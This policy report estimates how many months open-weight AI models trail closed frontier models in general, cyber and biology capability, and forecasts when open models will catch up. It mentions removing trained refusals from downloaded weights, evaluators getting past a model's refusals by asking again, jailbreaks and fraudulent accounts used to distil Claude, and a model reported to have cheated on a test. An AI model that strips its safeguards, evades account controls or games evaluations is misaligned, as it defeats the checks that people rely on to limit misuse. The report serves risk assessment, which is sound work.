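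Cloutier and colleagues argue that the lag is shrinking quickly and that open models take half as long to catch up in each new era. Open models took 8.5 months in the reasoning era and 4.8 or 6 months in the current one, depending on whether the starting point is Claude Opus 4.5 or GPT-5.2. The claim rests on three eras, and the researchers picked the starting models and tests partly by judgement. A fall from 8.5 months to 6 is also well short of a halving. Raschka's series gives less support to a steady decline. Llama 3.1 was 71 days behind when it came out in July 2024, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind, Kimi K3 95 days and Kimi K3.1 Pro 64 days.

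Cloutier and colleagues also observe that the gap moves in cycles, which fits the evidence better. The gap widens when a closed developer makes an advance and narrows as other developers work out how to reproduce it. Shorter cycles occur within a single year. In September 2026, Kimi K3 was nine points behind Claude Fable 5.1 on the latest version of the Artificial Analysis index. The software developer Simon Willison reported that Kimi K3.1 Pro then scored 55, two points above Fable 5.1 and three below the leader, Claude Opus 5.5. By 3 December, Claude Fable 5.2 was ahead again on Raschka's frozen index, with 368 points to K3.1 Pro's 337. Measuring the gap just after a major release, open or closed, will therefore give an unusual result.

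Extending a trend line through such cycles is risky. Doubleword predicted in its title that an open model would reach the frontier on 3 December 2026, the day Raschka's index showed the 31-point gap. Doubleword's own average lag across the 18 measures had stayed almost flat, at just under five months. Extending Mozilla's fit would give a similar forecast. In that fit, the time horizon of open models doubles every 3.9 months and that of closed models every 5.5 months. If both rates held, open models would close a 4.4-month lag in about 11 months and then take the lead. Nothing in the record since January 2025 suggests the rates will hold that long.

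### Models that laboratories hold back

These estimates compare open models with closed models that have public scores, so they leave out models that the leading laboratories have built but not released. Epoch AI says that its estimate may be too low because laboratories withhold some of their best models over safety, commercial or competitive concerns. For example, its data include Google DeepMind's AI co-mathematician, which is marked as unreleased and has no ECI score.

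The missing time can be substantial. According to Cloutier and colleagues, OpenAI finished training GPT-4 218 days before releasing it. They assume that Anthropic finished training Claude Mythos in mid-February 2026, which would mean that 114 days passed before the public could use a model of that generation, Claude Fable 5. If an open model matched Fable 5 four months after Fable 5's release, it would do so nearly eight months after Anthropic had the capability. Open developers also take some time to publish a finished model, so the lag between the laboratories would be a little shorter.

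Delaying the release of models affects the size of the lag more than its trend. Laboratories were already delaying releases in 2023, and GPT-4's delay was almost twice as long as the one assumed for Mythos. Two cases are too few to show that delays are getting shorter, but they don't suggest that a growing backlog of unreleased models explains the fall in the measured lag.

The extra months help officials only if the laboratory tells them about the model or gives a government institute early access. Otherwise, officials have only the public lag.

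### When people can run the weights

An open model's release involves several dates: when its developer announces it, when the developer publishes the weights, and when a given person can run them. Analysts at RedMonk found that the delay between announcement and publication has been growing, and that developers now wait more for commercial reasons than for safety reviews (@IT). Meta published the weights of Llama 2 on the day it announced the model, but waited 96 days after announcing Llama 3.1 to publish its weights.

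Most people cannot run the largest models even after the weights are public. Kimi K3's weights are about 1.56 terabytes. Tom's Hardware reports that running the model requires at least eight of Nvidia's GB300 data-centre processors, and that Mozilla's configuration for serving it to many users lists 64 or more. Mozilla describes K3 as open but says most people who have a copy cannot run it. The best open model that fits on a single server scored 10 points below the top of the Artificial Analysis index, and the best that fits on a single processor scored 23 points below.

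Smaller open models take longer to catch up. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card match the frontier within a year. If the largest open models are four months behind, people with an ordinary gaming computer may have to wait up to eight months more for the same capability. Epoch AI's finding is more than a year old, and the 23-point difference in Mozilla's chart is a reason to check it again.

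For an intelligence service or a well-funded criminal group, the relevant date is when the weights are released, because such a group can buy or rent eight processors, remove the model's trained refusals and run it unmonitored. The same date applies to any threat in which a few skilled people use the model to make something they sell, such as ransomware tools, because their customers don't need to run the model.

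Someone with little money can use K3 almost as soon, through a company that hosts it, but the host can see the requests and can block them or close the account. A person working alone on a biological weapon would have good reason to avoid hosts, so the consumer-hardware date may be more important for this threat. That date also matters most for abuse that many individuals commit at home, such as making sexual images of people without their consent. Hosting companies and cloud providers can stop some misuse of a large open model until that date, after which users no longer need them.

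## Estimates of the lag in cyber and biological capability

An agency preparing for AI-assisted ransomware or a biological weapon needs to know how far open models lag in that capability. The general lag is an average over many skills, and open models trail further in some than in others. CAISI compared Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, an open model from November 2025, with models including OpenAI's closed GPT-5 and open gpt-oss, both released in August 2025.

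| Test (% of tasks solved) | GPT-5 (closed) | Kimi K2 Thinking (open) | gpt-oss (open) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (general knowledge) | 89.8 | 89.3 | 85.5 |
| GPQA (science) | 86.9 | 83.8 | 71.2 |
| SMT 2025 (mathematics) | 91.8 | 93.1 | 82.3 |
| CVE-Bench (attacks on web applications) | 65.6 | 50.5 | 42.2 |
| Cybench (capture-the-flag) | 73.5 | 40.0 | 49.5 |

K2 Thinking was 15 and 33.5 percentage points behind GPT-5 on the two hacking tests, so an official who saw only the first three rows could wrongly conclude that open models had caught up in three months. On Cybench, K2 Thinking also trailed another open model, gpt-oss, which scored lower than it on everything else in the table. Evaluators who test only the open model with the best general score can therefore miss the one most capable of a given kind of harm. CAISI had seen a similar pattern in DeepSeek's models. According to Cybernews'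 *DeepSeek popularity raises concerns*, the best American model solved 20% to 80% more software and cyber tasks than the best DeepSeek model, but the two did about equally well on science questions.

The general lag can also overstate the lag in cyber capability. In July 2026, CAISI found that GLM-5.2 was similar overall to GPT-5.2, a closed model six months older, but that its cyber capabilities were similar to those of Claude Opus 4.6, which was only four months older. An agency that relied on the general lag would have expected an open-weight model to reach that level of cyber capability two months later than it did. The lag can differ even between related skills, as GLM-5.2 did significantly worse than Opus 4.6 on one of CAISI's own software tests.

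### AISI's comparison of July 2026

The most detailed public measurement of the cyber lag comes from AISI, which tested GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro because each was a candidate for the most cyber-capable open model at its release. Each model had five attempts at each of AISI's 70 narrow tasks, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. AISI then looked for earlier closed models with similar average success rates.

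GLM-5.2 did about as well at all four levels of difficulty as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older. V4 Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older. The small token budget does not explain the short lag, because each open model still matched the same closed ones when AISI raised the limit to 50 million tokens and used its full set of 96 tasks.

The lag was longer on cyber ranges. AISI generally gave each model ten runs at "The Last Ones", its simulated company network, with up to 100 million tokens per run. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. V4 Pro did not get as far as Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was behind the cyber frontier even at release. V4 Pro therefore lagged the frontier by at least seven months on this range. AISI's other ranges gave broadly similar results.

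AISI had found lags of 6 to 10 months in internal tests of open models released between January and September 2025. It concluded that the gap had since narrowed. The evidence for this comes mostly from the narrow tasks, because the lag of about seven months on the cyber ranges is still within the earlier 6 to 10 months.

AISI also compared costs using the developers' advertised prices. The figures for narrow tasks cover only tasks that both models in a pair solved on every attempt.

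| Pair | Model | Cost per narrow task | Cost of a 100-million-token range run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Claude Opus 4.6 | $15.17 | about $85 |
| 1 | GLM-5.2 | $6.12 | $46 |
| 2 | Claude Opus 4.5 | $12.50 | about $85 |
| 2 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | $0.28 | $1.19 |

AISI gave every model the same number of tokens, but an attacker is more likely to have a fixed budget, which buys more attempts with a cheaper model. One range run with Opus 4.5 costs as much as 71 runs with V4 Pro. If a cheap model had a 2% chance of completing an attack, 71 independent attempts would give it a 76% chance of succeeding at least once. Repeated attempts help less against a network whose owner notices failed ones, and they don't help if the model lacks a skill that the attack requires.

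AISI cautioned that the study covers only cyber and should not be used to infer the lag in other capabilities. It also said it had probably underestimated the open models slightly because it did not adapt its tools to them. V4 Pro occasionally refused a task, mostly in reverse engineering, but AISI got around this by asking again.

### Other cyber estimates

CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2 agrees with AISI's result on narrow tasks, although its gap to the newest closed models varied by test. On CTF-Archive-Diamond, a set of difficult capture-the-flag puzzles, GLM-5.2 scored 39%, Mythos Preview 66% and GPT-5.5 71%. On ExploitBench, the browser-attack test, Mythos Preview led with 57% and GPT-5.5 scored 41%.

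According to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*, Lyptus Research measured time horizons on 291 cyber tasks and estimated that open models were 5.7 months behind the best closed models. The leading models' time horizon had doubled every 5.7 months since 2024, so open models could handle tasks about half as long as the best closed models could.

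Epoch AI's Cyber ECI combines about 15 cyber benchmarks in much the same way as its general index. The scores come from public leaderboards, developers' reports and AISI's charts (Epoch AI, *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?*, 2026). Epoch AI adjusts for tests on which a perfect score is impossible. For example, ExploitGym tests whether models can take control of software through 898 real flaws, but its creators estimated that only 60% to 70% of the flaws allow this, so Epoch AI treats 65% as full marks. On this index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months.

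In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that Z.ai's GLM-5.3, the best open model on the Cyber ECI, scored where the closed frontier had been six to seven months earlier. The lag in a single skill can be shorter than this average. Kumari reported in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (2026) that GLM-5.3, released in August, built 50 full browser exploits in 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview, released in April.

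The index mostly measures how well models build exploits, which are programs that take advantage of a known flaw. Finding the flaw is a separate skill, and the best models had nearly maxed out every test of it that Epoch AI knew of. Open models may be closer to the frontier at finding flaws than at building exploits. The security startup AISLE claims that even some small open models recognise several of the flaws Anthropic used to demonstrate Mythos Preview. But recognising a flaw in a short piece of code is easier than finding it in a large program.

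Irregular's CyScenarioBench tests whether a model can plan and carry out a complete attack with several dependent stages. GLM-5.3 completed three of the 13 scenarios at least once, according to Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026). Irregular first saw this kind of progress in a closed model with GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, which implies a lag of about eight months.

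| Source | Open model | Test | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | Narrow tasks | 4 |
| AISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Narrow tasks | 5 |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | Cyber ranges | Almost 7 |
| AISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | "The Last Ones" | At least 7 |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Combined cyber scale | 4 |
| Lyptus Research, in The Decoder | Open models generally | Time horizons | 5.7 |
| Epoch AI | GLM-5.3 | Cyber ECI | 6–7 |
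| Irregular, in Help Net Security | GLM-5.3 | CyScenarioBench | About 8 |

### Kimi K3

In July 2026, Kimi K3 overtook GLM-5.2 as the most capable open model on the cyber tests that UK AISI and CAISI ran jointly. It was still far behind the best American models.

| Measure | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | 76% |
| ExploitBench tasks with full code execution | 0 of 41 | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 |
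| Average step reached in "The Last Ones" (of 32) | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |

Full code execution, the most serious outcome the test measures, lets the attacker run any program on the target. The small differences in the table deserve less weight. CAISI had scored GLM-5.2 at 21.4% on ExploitBench only two weeks earlier, so a difference of two or three points on this test means little. The way Moonshot's K3 was hosted also limited the institutes to a few tests, and its combined cyber score depends on ExploitBench alone.

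K3 finished "The Last Ones" in one of ten attempts, while the two most reliable closed models finished it in six and seven. The lag therefore depends on what counts as a match. Mythos Preview became the first closed model to finish the range in April, and K3 finished it less than four months later. However, K3 fell short of the 50% success rate set in the hospital ransomware example, and no open model had yet reached that threshold. Because K3 made only ten attempts, its true success rate could be anywhere from about 0.3% to 45%.

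K3's weakness in cyber is surprising because the model came within three points of the best closed model on the Artificial Analysis index. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation (training one model on another's outputs) could explain it. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, had accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Claude Fable. Anthropic's classifiers block advanced hacking requests, so training on Claude's answers would have improved K3's programming a lot but its hacking only a little.

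If this is right, safeguards on closed models also lengthen the cyber lag, and a widely shared method of bypassing them could shorten it. But timing could also explain K3's result, because the closed models had made their large jump in cyber only three months earlier and Moonshot may not have had time to respond. GLM-5.2 also shows that open models are not always weaker in cyber than in general capability.

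### Why longer attacks show longer lags

GLM-5.2 was four months behind on AISI's narrow tasks and almost seven on its cyber ranges. An obvious explanation is that small weaknesses compound over a long attack. Suppose an attack has 32 steps, and a model must succeed at every one. A model that succeeds at each step 98% of the time would complete the attack in 52% of attempts, while one that succeeds 95% of the time would complete it in 19%.

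This widens the capability gap from 3 percentage points on a single step to 33 on the whole attack, but it does not lengthen the lag. If an open model reaches 95% per step five months after the first closed model did, it is also five months behind in reaching 19% on the whole attack. The lag would be longer only if open models were further behind in something that long attacks require and short tasks do not.

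Open-weight models may be worse at keeping to a plan and recovering from mistakes. GLM-5.2 reached step 7 of "The Last Ones" with slightly fewer tokens than any other model and kept pace with Opus 4.6 until step 11, where it stalled. In Irregular's *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, it often explored the network or completed an early stage of the attack, but it never finished a scenario. A single missing technique could also explain these results, because a model that cannot get past one step never reaches the rest. AISI could not tell these explanations apart. The difference matters because a human hacker could help a model past one difficult step but would have to supervise a model that keeps losing track of its plan.

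Part of the difference may also be chance. AISI has far fewer ranges than narrow tasks and treats the range results as weaker evidence. Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 came out less than three months apart, so a single model release separates a lag of four months from one of almost seven. If GLM-5.2 had completed a few more steps, most of the difference would have disappeared.

### Whether the tests underrate open models

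Evaluators have had years to adapt their tools to closed models, so their tests may underestimate a new open model that needs different settings. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 scored 5% to 10% lower in mathematics without a prompt that Z.ai recommends. CAISI also left the model's trained refusals in place, although anyone with the weights can remove them. The refusals probably had little effect on the hacking scores, since GLM-5.2 did not refuse any of the ten exploit-building tasks that CAISI checked for refusals.

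People who download open models can also combine them. *DeepSeek v4 thinks different* reports that V4 Pro and GLM 5.1 together materially improved on earlier open models in a test of simulated break-ins, but that V4 Pro alone did not. Standard evaluations would not detect this improvement because they test one model at a time.

The token budget can matter more than any of these choices. When Lyptus Research raised the budget from two million tokens to ten million, the time horizon of GPT-5.3-Codex rose from 3.1 hours to 10.5 hours. At a doubling time of 5.7 months, that increase equals ten months of progress, which is longer than any lag in the table above. An attacker who runs an open model with a large token budget could therefore match the capability that evaluators measured when they tested a newer closed model with a small budget.

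Some errors make models look better than they are. Irregular planted flaws in open-source code and had GLM-5.3 look for them. The model's memory of the original code contributed to about 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined. Closed models also use memory in this way, so the effect on the lag is unclear. Under-elicitation makes models look worse than they are and probably affects open models more than closed ones, so the true cyber lag is likely to be somewhat shorter than the measured one.

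### The thinner evidence on biology

Estimates of the lag in biology are few and rough. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that the non-profit SaferAI judged GLM-5.2 to be a few months behind in biology as well as cyber. OpenAI's 2025 study found that gpt-oss, even after OpenAI had fine-tuned it for biology, did worse than o3, a closed model almost four months older. This sets a lower limit of almost four months on the lag at that time.

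General science tests give a similar lower limit for the lag. On GPQA, which covers biology, chemistry and physics, Kimi K2 Thinking scored 84%, between Claude Opus 4 (79%, May 2025) and GPT-5 (87%, August 2025). GPT-5 came out three months before K2 Thinking, so the lag at the 84% level was at least three months, and longer if a closed model that CAISI did not include had reached that level earlier. By June 2026, GLM-5.2 scored 91%, the same as the newer Claude Opus 4.8, but models are hard to tell apart at scores that high.

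A reasonable range for the biology lag is therefore three to ten months. The upper end is an assumption based on estimates of the lag in general capability on private benchmarks. The lower half seems more likely for biology question sets, because they mostly test knowledge, and open models have been closest to closed ones on knowledge tests.

Better data would narrow the range only slowly, because scores on the hardest biology tests rise gradually. o3 scored 43.8% on the Virology Capabilities Test in April 2025. A year later, SecureBio, a non-profit that helped create the test, reported that a pre-release version of GPT-5.5 scored 52.0%, higher than the score of any expert who had taken it. At that rate of about 0.7 points a month, an error of three points in an open model's score would change the estimated lag by more than four months. Such errors are easy to make, for instance by comparing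 a model that took the full test with a text-only model that had to skip the questions with images.

Refusals also make the lag harder to estimate. On SecureBio's test of knowledge about especially dangerous human pathogens, Claude Opus 4 refused more than 90% of the questions and GPT-5.4 refused 35%. If evaluators count refusals as wrong answers, an open model that answers everything seems to have caught up when it hasn't. If they exclude refusals, they compare the models on different questions, and the remaining questions may be easier. CAISI's biology test of GLM-5.2 measured how often and in how much detail the model answered sensitive questions, but not whether the answers were correct, so it does not help estimate the lag.

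Evaluators could estimate the lag much better with the tests they already have. AISI has studied more than 30 advanced systems in fields including biology and chemistry, and it could match open models to earlier closed ones in those fields, as it did in cyber. This would still measure only the lag in answering questions. The 2025 laboratory trial found no significant benefit from closed models for novices, so an open model that answers questions equally well may not help novices much in a laboratory either.

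### Where open models come first

Some tools have no earlier closed model to test. The Arc Institute, a non-profit laboratory in California, released Evo 2 in February 2025 with its weights, code and training data. Evo 2 works with DNA much as a language model works with text, and it can predict the effects of mutations and write new sequences. The original Evo was also released openly. Both models' weights had been public for at least seven months when researchers at Arc and Stanford University reported that they had used Evo models to design 16 working viruses that infect bacteria.

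Some biological design tools do not follow this pattern. Google DeepMind introduced AlphaFold 3, which predicts the shapes of proteins and other molecules, as a web service in May 2024. Other groups published open models of similar accuracy within about six months. Officials therefore need to check each type of tool before assuming they will have any warning.

When an open tool does come first, its training data can be an early indicator, because developers choose the data before they train the model. Arc excluded viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms from Evo 2's training data to make the model less useful for harm. Other researchers later restored some of the missing ability by fine-tuning the model on human viruses, so evaluators should also measure how much data and money that takes. Developers often train small versions of a model before the largest one. If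 the bigger of these small versions are better at a dangerous task, evaluators have a warning about the largest model while its weights are still private.

Tests of closed language models can still help predict who will be able to use protein design tools. SecureBio's ABLE test has nine tasks in which an AI agent plans a protein design, runs the open design program ProteinMPNN and judges results from AlphaFold 3. A pre-release version of GPT-5.5 performed about as well as other leading models when it did not refuse, but it refused so often that the result is uncertain. Once agents can do this work reliably, people will need less training to use design tools that are already public. If an open-weight agent could do it equally well, refusals would no longer be an obstacle either.

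With image generators, by contrast, closed models had the general ability first but gave little warning of the harm. OpenAI announced DALL·E 2 in April 2022, four months before Stability AI published the weights of Stable Diffusion. OpenAI had removed sexual images from DALL·E 2's training data and blocked requests for them, so a test of the finished service would have produced almost none. People then fine-tuned Stable Diffusion to make sexual images. In October 2023, the Internet Watch Foundation, a British hotline, reported that users of one dark-web forum had posted more than 20,000 AI-generated images in a month. It judged almost 3,000 of them to be criminal images of child sexual abuse. Deepfakes of adults did not have even a general closed predecessor, as face-swapping programs had spread as free code since late 2017.

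Evaluators generally cannot test directly whether a model can produce child abuse images, because making them is a crime. In November 2025, the British government proposed a law that would let authorised organisations run such tests. Other evaluators can measure legal substitutes, such as how realistic a generator's pictures of consenting adults are, how many photographs it needs to reproduce a person's face and whether it runs on an ordinary computer. They can also search the training data for abuse images. In December 2023, Stanford researchers confirmed about 1,000 in LAION-5B, a public collection from which Stability AI had drawn Stable Diffusion's training data. A search before training would have found this problem before anyone could download the model.

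## Forecasting when an open model will catch up

The simplest way to forecast when an open model will match a closed one is to add a typical past lag to the closed model's release date. For example, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, and it scored 162.5 on the ECI, higher than any earlier model. Open models had taken a median of 7.2 months to match earlier record-setters on this index, so this method predicts that an open model will match Fable 5 in mid-January 2027.

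Past lags varied a lot around that median, so an official deciding when new defences must be ready also needs to know how likely an open model is to have caught up by each of several dates.

### From past lags to probabilities

By 1 September 2026, Epoch AI's data contained 13 closed models that had set a record on the index since the first reasoning models appeared, and open models had matched ten of them. The lags in this table are calculated from Epoch AI's scores and dates.

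| Closed model | Released | First open model to score as high | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 12 September 2024 | DeepSeek-R1 | 4.3 |
| o1 | 17 December 2024 | Qwen3 (July 2025 version) | 7.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 31 March 2025 | Qwen3 (July 2025 version) | 3.8 |
| o3 | 16 April 2025 | Kimi K2.5 | 9.4 |
| o3-pro | 10 June 2025 | Kimi K2.5 | 7.6 |
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | GLM-5.1 | 8.0 |
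| GPT-5 Pro | 7 October 2025 | GLM-5.1 | 6.0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18 November 2025 | Kimi K3 | 7.9 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 11 December 2025 | Kimi K3 | 7.1 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 5 February 2026 | Kimi K3 | 5.3 |

The three K3 lags are measured to the day Moonshot launched the model, and could be up to 11 days longer if measured to the release of its weights. These lags are longer than Epoch AI's average of four months partly because near-ties don't count as matches here.

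Of the ten waits, none ended within three months, four ended within six months, nine within nine months, and all ten within a year. A forecaster can use these shares as probabilities. As of 1 September, no open model had matched GPT-5.4 Pro, GPT-5.5 Pro or Fable 5 after 5.9, 4.3 and 2.8 months respectively. Using the Kaplan–Meier method to include these unfinished waits barely changes the probabilities.

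The small number of cases matters more. Only five open releases ended the ten waits, and K3 ended three of them. Averaging the lags for each release leaves five cases, of 4.3, 5.5, 6.8, 7.0 and 8.5 months. With so few, a forecaster can add two imaginary cases, one ending before the date in question and one after it. This correction, Laplace's rule of succession, keeps the estimated probability from being 0% or 100%.

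| Months after closed release | Date for Fable 5 | Share of the ten lags | Including unfinished waits | Five cases, with Laplace's rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 9 September 2026 | 0% | 0% | 14% |
| 6 | 9 December 2026 | 40% | 37% | 43% |
| 9 | 9 March 2027 | 90% | 89% | 86% |
| 12 | 9 June 2027 | 100% | 100% | 86% |

The last column is the safest to use, but the five cases are not fully independent. Four Chinese developers made all five models, and they face the same chip restrictions and learn from one another's published work. A longer record supports leaving some room in the forecast for a late match. Epoch AI found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by seven months on average since 2023, but by as much as 14 months at one point.

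The forecast should change as time passes without a match. Six of the ten waits lasted longer than six months, and five of those six ended by month nine. So if a closed model is still unmatched after six months, the chance that an open model will match it in the next three is about 83%, before any correction for the small sample.

A forecaster also has to name the test that will decide whether the forecast was right. On the Artificial Analysis index, Kimi K3.1 Pro overtook Fable 5's successor only about five months after Fable 5's release. For a cyber capability, AISI's lags of four to seven months are a better starting point than any general index. With those lags, a skill that a closed model first showed on 1 December 2026 would reach open models between April and July 2027. With the lags of six to ten months that AISI measured for open models from 2025, it would reach them between June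 and October.

### Extending the open models' own trend line

Forecasters can also extrapolate from open models' scores instead of using past lags. Eleven open models set an open-weight record on the ECI between January 2025 and July 2026. A straight line fitted to their scores rises by 10.4 points a year and reaches Fable 5's score in May 2027, four months later than the lag rule predicts.

Almost all of the difference comes from K3, which scored 3.4 points above the line. Anyone can still download K3, so the best open score cannot fall back to the line. Starting from K3's actual score and adding 10.4 points a year gives mid-January 2027, the same as the lag rule. Leaving K3 out of the fit gives August 2027.

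scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, made a similar forecast for Claude Mythos Preview, which had no official ECI score. The analysis estimated its score at 161 and extended the trend for Chinese models. They would reach 161 on 7 March 2027, 11 months after Mythos Preview's announcement, with a 90% interval from late December 2026 to mid-June 2027. Lines fitted to Moonshot and Z.ai separately reached 161 in the last days of December. Yet scaling01 put K3 only about five months behind the closed models it had already matched. The forecast used a preliminary score of 155.5 for K3, which Epoch AI later put at 157.3, so the dates are probably somewhat late.

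The two methods give the same date when closed and open models improve at the same steady rate, but different dates after a jump. If a new closed model scores five points above the closed trend, the lag rule still predicts a match after the usual wait, while a trend line rising by 10.4 points a year adds almost six months to that wait. The methods also disagree when open models improve more slowly than closed ones, as they did on this index, or when one open release is unusually good.

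The better method depends on what limits open developers. If they mostly copy closed models, a jump in those models gives them more to copy, so the lag rule should work well. If they are short of computing power, their own past pace is the better guide. An agency should prepare for the earlier date unless it has good evidence that a cause of the lag has changed.

### Computing power and chip access

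Developers with less computing power take longer to catch up, because they need it for pretraining, the first stage of training, and for the experiments that come before it. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai combined.

However, a tenfold disadvantage in compute need not mean a very long delay. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 with 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about an eleventh of its speculative figure for GPT-5. K2.5 came within two points of GPT-5 on the ECI less than six months after GPT-5's release.

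The United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since 2022, so Chinese developers have rented many of them abroad. Hindustan Times' *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard* cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that this remote access provides nearly a quarter of China's AI computing power and smuggled chips another fifth.

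A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 restricts Chinese companies' remote access to computing power. Data centres outside the United States now need a licence to provide these companies with more than the equivalent of about 750 Nvidia H100 chips, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*. VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) reports that some operators already providing such services have until 17 February 2027 to get permission, and that officials will decide case by case.

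Moonshot is especially exposed because it rents its computing power and prefers overseas providers. A person familiar with its operations told Reuters that the interval between its major releases could grow from six months to a year or more if it lost all overseas access. Its next flagship, Kimi K4, might then arrive around the middle of 2027. If releases are evenly spaced, the average wait between a capability appearing at a random time and the developer's next release is half the interval. Lengthening the interval from six months to a year would therefore add about three months to the lag if no other developer filled the gap.

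A forecaster can account for this possible delay in the probabilities for a closed model released around the end of 2026. Adding three months to each of the ten past lags gives a 0% chance of a match by month six, 40% by month nine and 90% by month twelve. If the forecaster thinks the chip rule has an even chance of causing such a delay, averaging these figures with the unadjusted ones gives 20%, 65% and 95%. Officials who use the forecast should know that the even chance is a judgement.

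Other developers could fill the gap. Paul Triolo, a consultant, told VOA that Z.ai and DeepSeek had been working with Huawei on systems that use its chips, and that it would become clear in 2027 whether Chinese hardware can sustain long training runs. But one of Reuters' sources said the rule could also delay Z.ai's GLM-5.5, which was planned for November 2026, until the first quarter of 2027 or later. Chinese companies may also get around the rule, for example by leasing chips through middlemen in Japan or Kazakhstan.

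The number of licences granted by 17 February and Moonshot's attempts to rent computing power in Europe will be early signs of how much the rule matters. The clearest sign that the rule has lost its force would be a Chinese developer pretraining a flagship model entirely on Chinese chips.

### Distillation

A developer can distil a stronger model by having it write worked answers, grade another model's attempts or invent practice tasks. This saves experiments and expert labour, so it shortens the lag. Distillation can start only once the developer can send the stronger model requests, so open developers cannot distil a closed model that its developer withholds from the public.

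Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of the exchanges and DeepSeek for about 150,000. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. If this account is right, copying can begin almost as soon as a closed model goes on sale. Anthropic competes with these companies and supports chip controls, so it has an interest in how people interpret the numbers.

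The White House took up the allegations in a memorandum of 23 April 2026. It claimed that foreign entities, mainly in China, were running industrial-scale campaigns through proxy accounts and jailbreaks, according to Digital Policy Alert's *White House Office of Science and Technology Policy issued memorandum*. The memorandum named no companies (Defense One, 2026). It also stated that models made this way do not match the original's full performance and seem comparable only on selected benchmarks.

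Lebovic (2026), in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*, disputed that last point the next day. The evidence was a private test of ten break-in scenarios, built from flaws that Lebovic's team had found in real systems. GLM-5.1, allegedly distilled from Claude Opus 4.6, outperformed Opus 4.6 but did worse than Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. GLM-5.1 may have learned less from Claude than its accusers think, and Z.ai's own training may have made the difference. But if the allegation is true, a distilled model can score higher than the model it was distilled from, even in a dangerous skill.

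Distillation probably closes part of the gap in computing power. Epoch AI tentatively estimates that it lets a developer reach a given level of capability with several times less computing, but not ten times less. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), by a researcher at the AI company Zyphra, argues that data copied from another model mostly provides a starting point, and that the large gains come later, from reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check. This requires a model to learn from its own attempts.

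Closed developers' countermeasures against distillation now seem to be having an effect. Reuters' sources said that better safeguards had helped delay GLM-5.5 and had slowed Moonshot. One of them said Moonshot had started distilling Google's and Meta's models instead. Moonshot has denied that K3's performance came from distillation. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA that he expected the countermeasures to affect smaller updates first, and chip limits to affect mainly flagship models.

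The reported volume of distillation is a poor indicator. Anthropic counted 16 million exchanges in February 2026 and nearly 200 million in September, but part of the rise may reflect better detection or a longer list of suspects. Better indicators are which of the strongest closed models are on general sale, how carefully their developers vet customers, and whether users can see the models' reasoning. One strong model that is easy to copy can undo the effect of safeguards on the others.

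### Published methods and efficiency

Open developers also learn from papers, from staff who change jobs and from simply knowing that something is possible. Epoch AI gives the example of AlphaFold 2, which a small academic team nearly reproduced within seven months despite limited public information. Several imitators of OpenAI's first reasoning model also appeared within months.

If a training run takes three months, an open developer who understood a closed model perfectly on its release day would still be at least three months behind, unless the run had already started. All ten waits on the ECI lasted at least 3.8 months. Very short lags on other indexes probably mean either that the open developer was already working on the same idea or that the index doesn't measure everything the closed model can do.

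Suppose better algorithms cut the computing power needed for a given capability by a factor of four each year, and open developers have a tenth of the computing power of closed ones. Without other help, open developers would reach each level 20 months late. If the lag is only seven months, better algorithms account for a factor of about 2.2, and the remaining factor of 4.5 must come from other sources, such as distillation or faster copying. If closed developers shut off those sources, the lag could grow considerably even if chip supply stayed the same.

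Efficiency gains don't necessarily narrow the gap, because closed developers can also use the methods that DeepSeek and others publish, and some methods save more on very large training runs. But open publication helps open developers catch up with less duplicated work. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a US congressional commission, argues that China's open approach has let its developers stay close to the frontier despite limited computing power. By March 2026, people had made more than 100,000 variants of Alibaba's Qwen models.

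Evaluators can monitor this cause by tracking how much computing power it takes to reach a fixed score and whether DeepSeek and its rivals keep publishing their methods. If these developers stopped publishing, each would have to repeat more of the others' experiments.

### Gains from post-training alone

Post-training is everything a developer does to a model after pretraining, including fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. It takes much less time and computing power than training a new model from scratch, so an open model can improve suddenly between flagship releases. For example, DeepSeek built R1 by post-training its V3 model. V3 scored 133.1 on the ECI and R1, released 25 days later, scored 139.7, an increase that takes the closed frontier almost six months.

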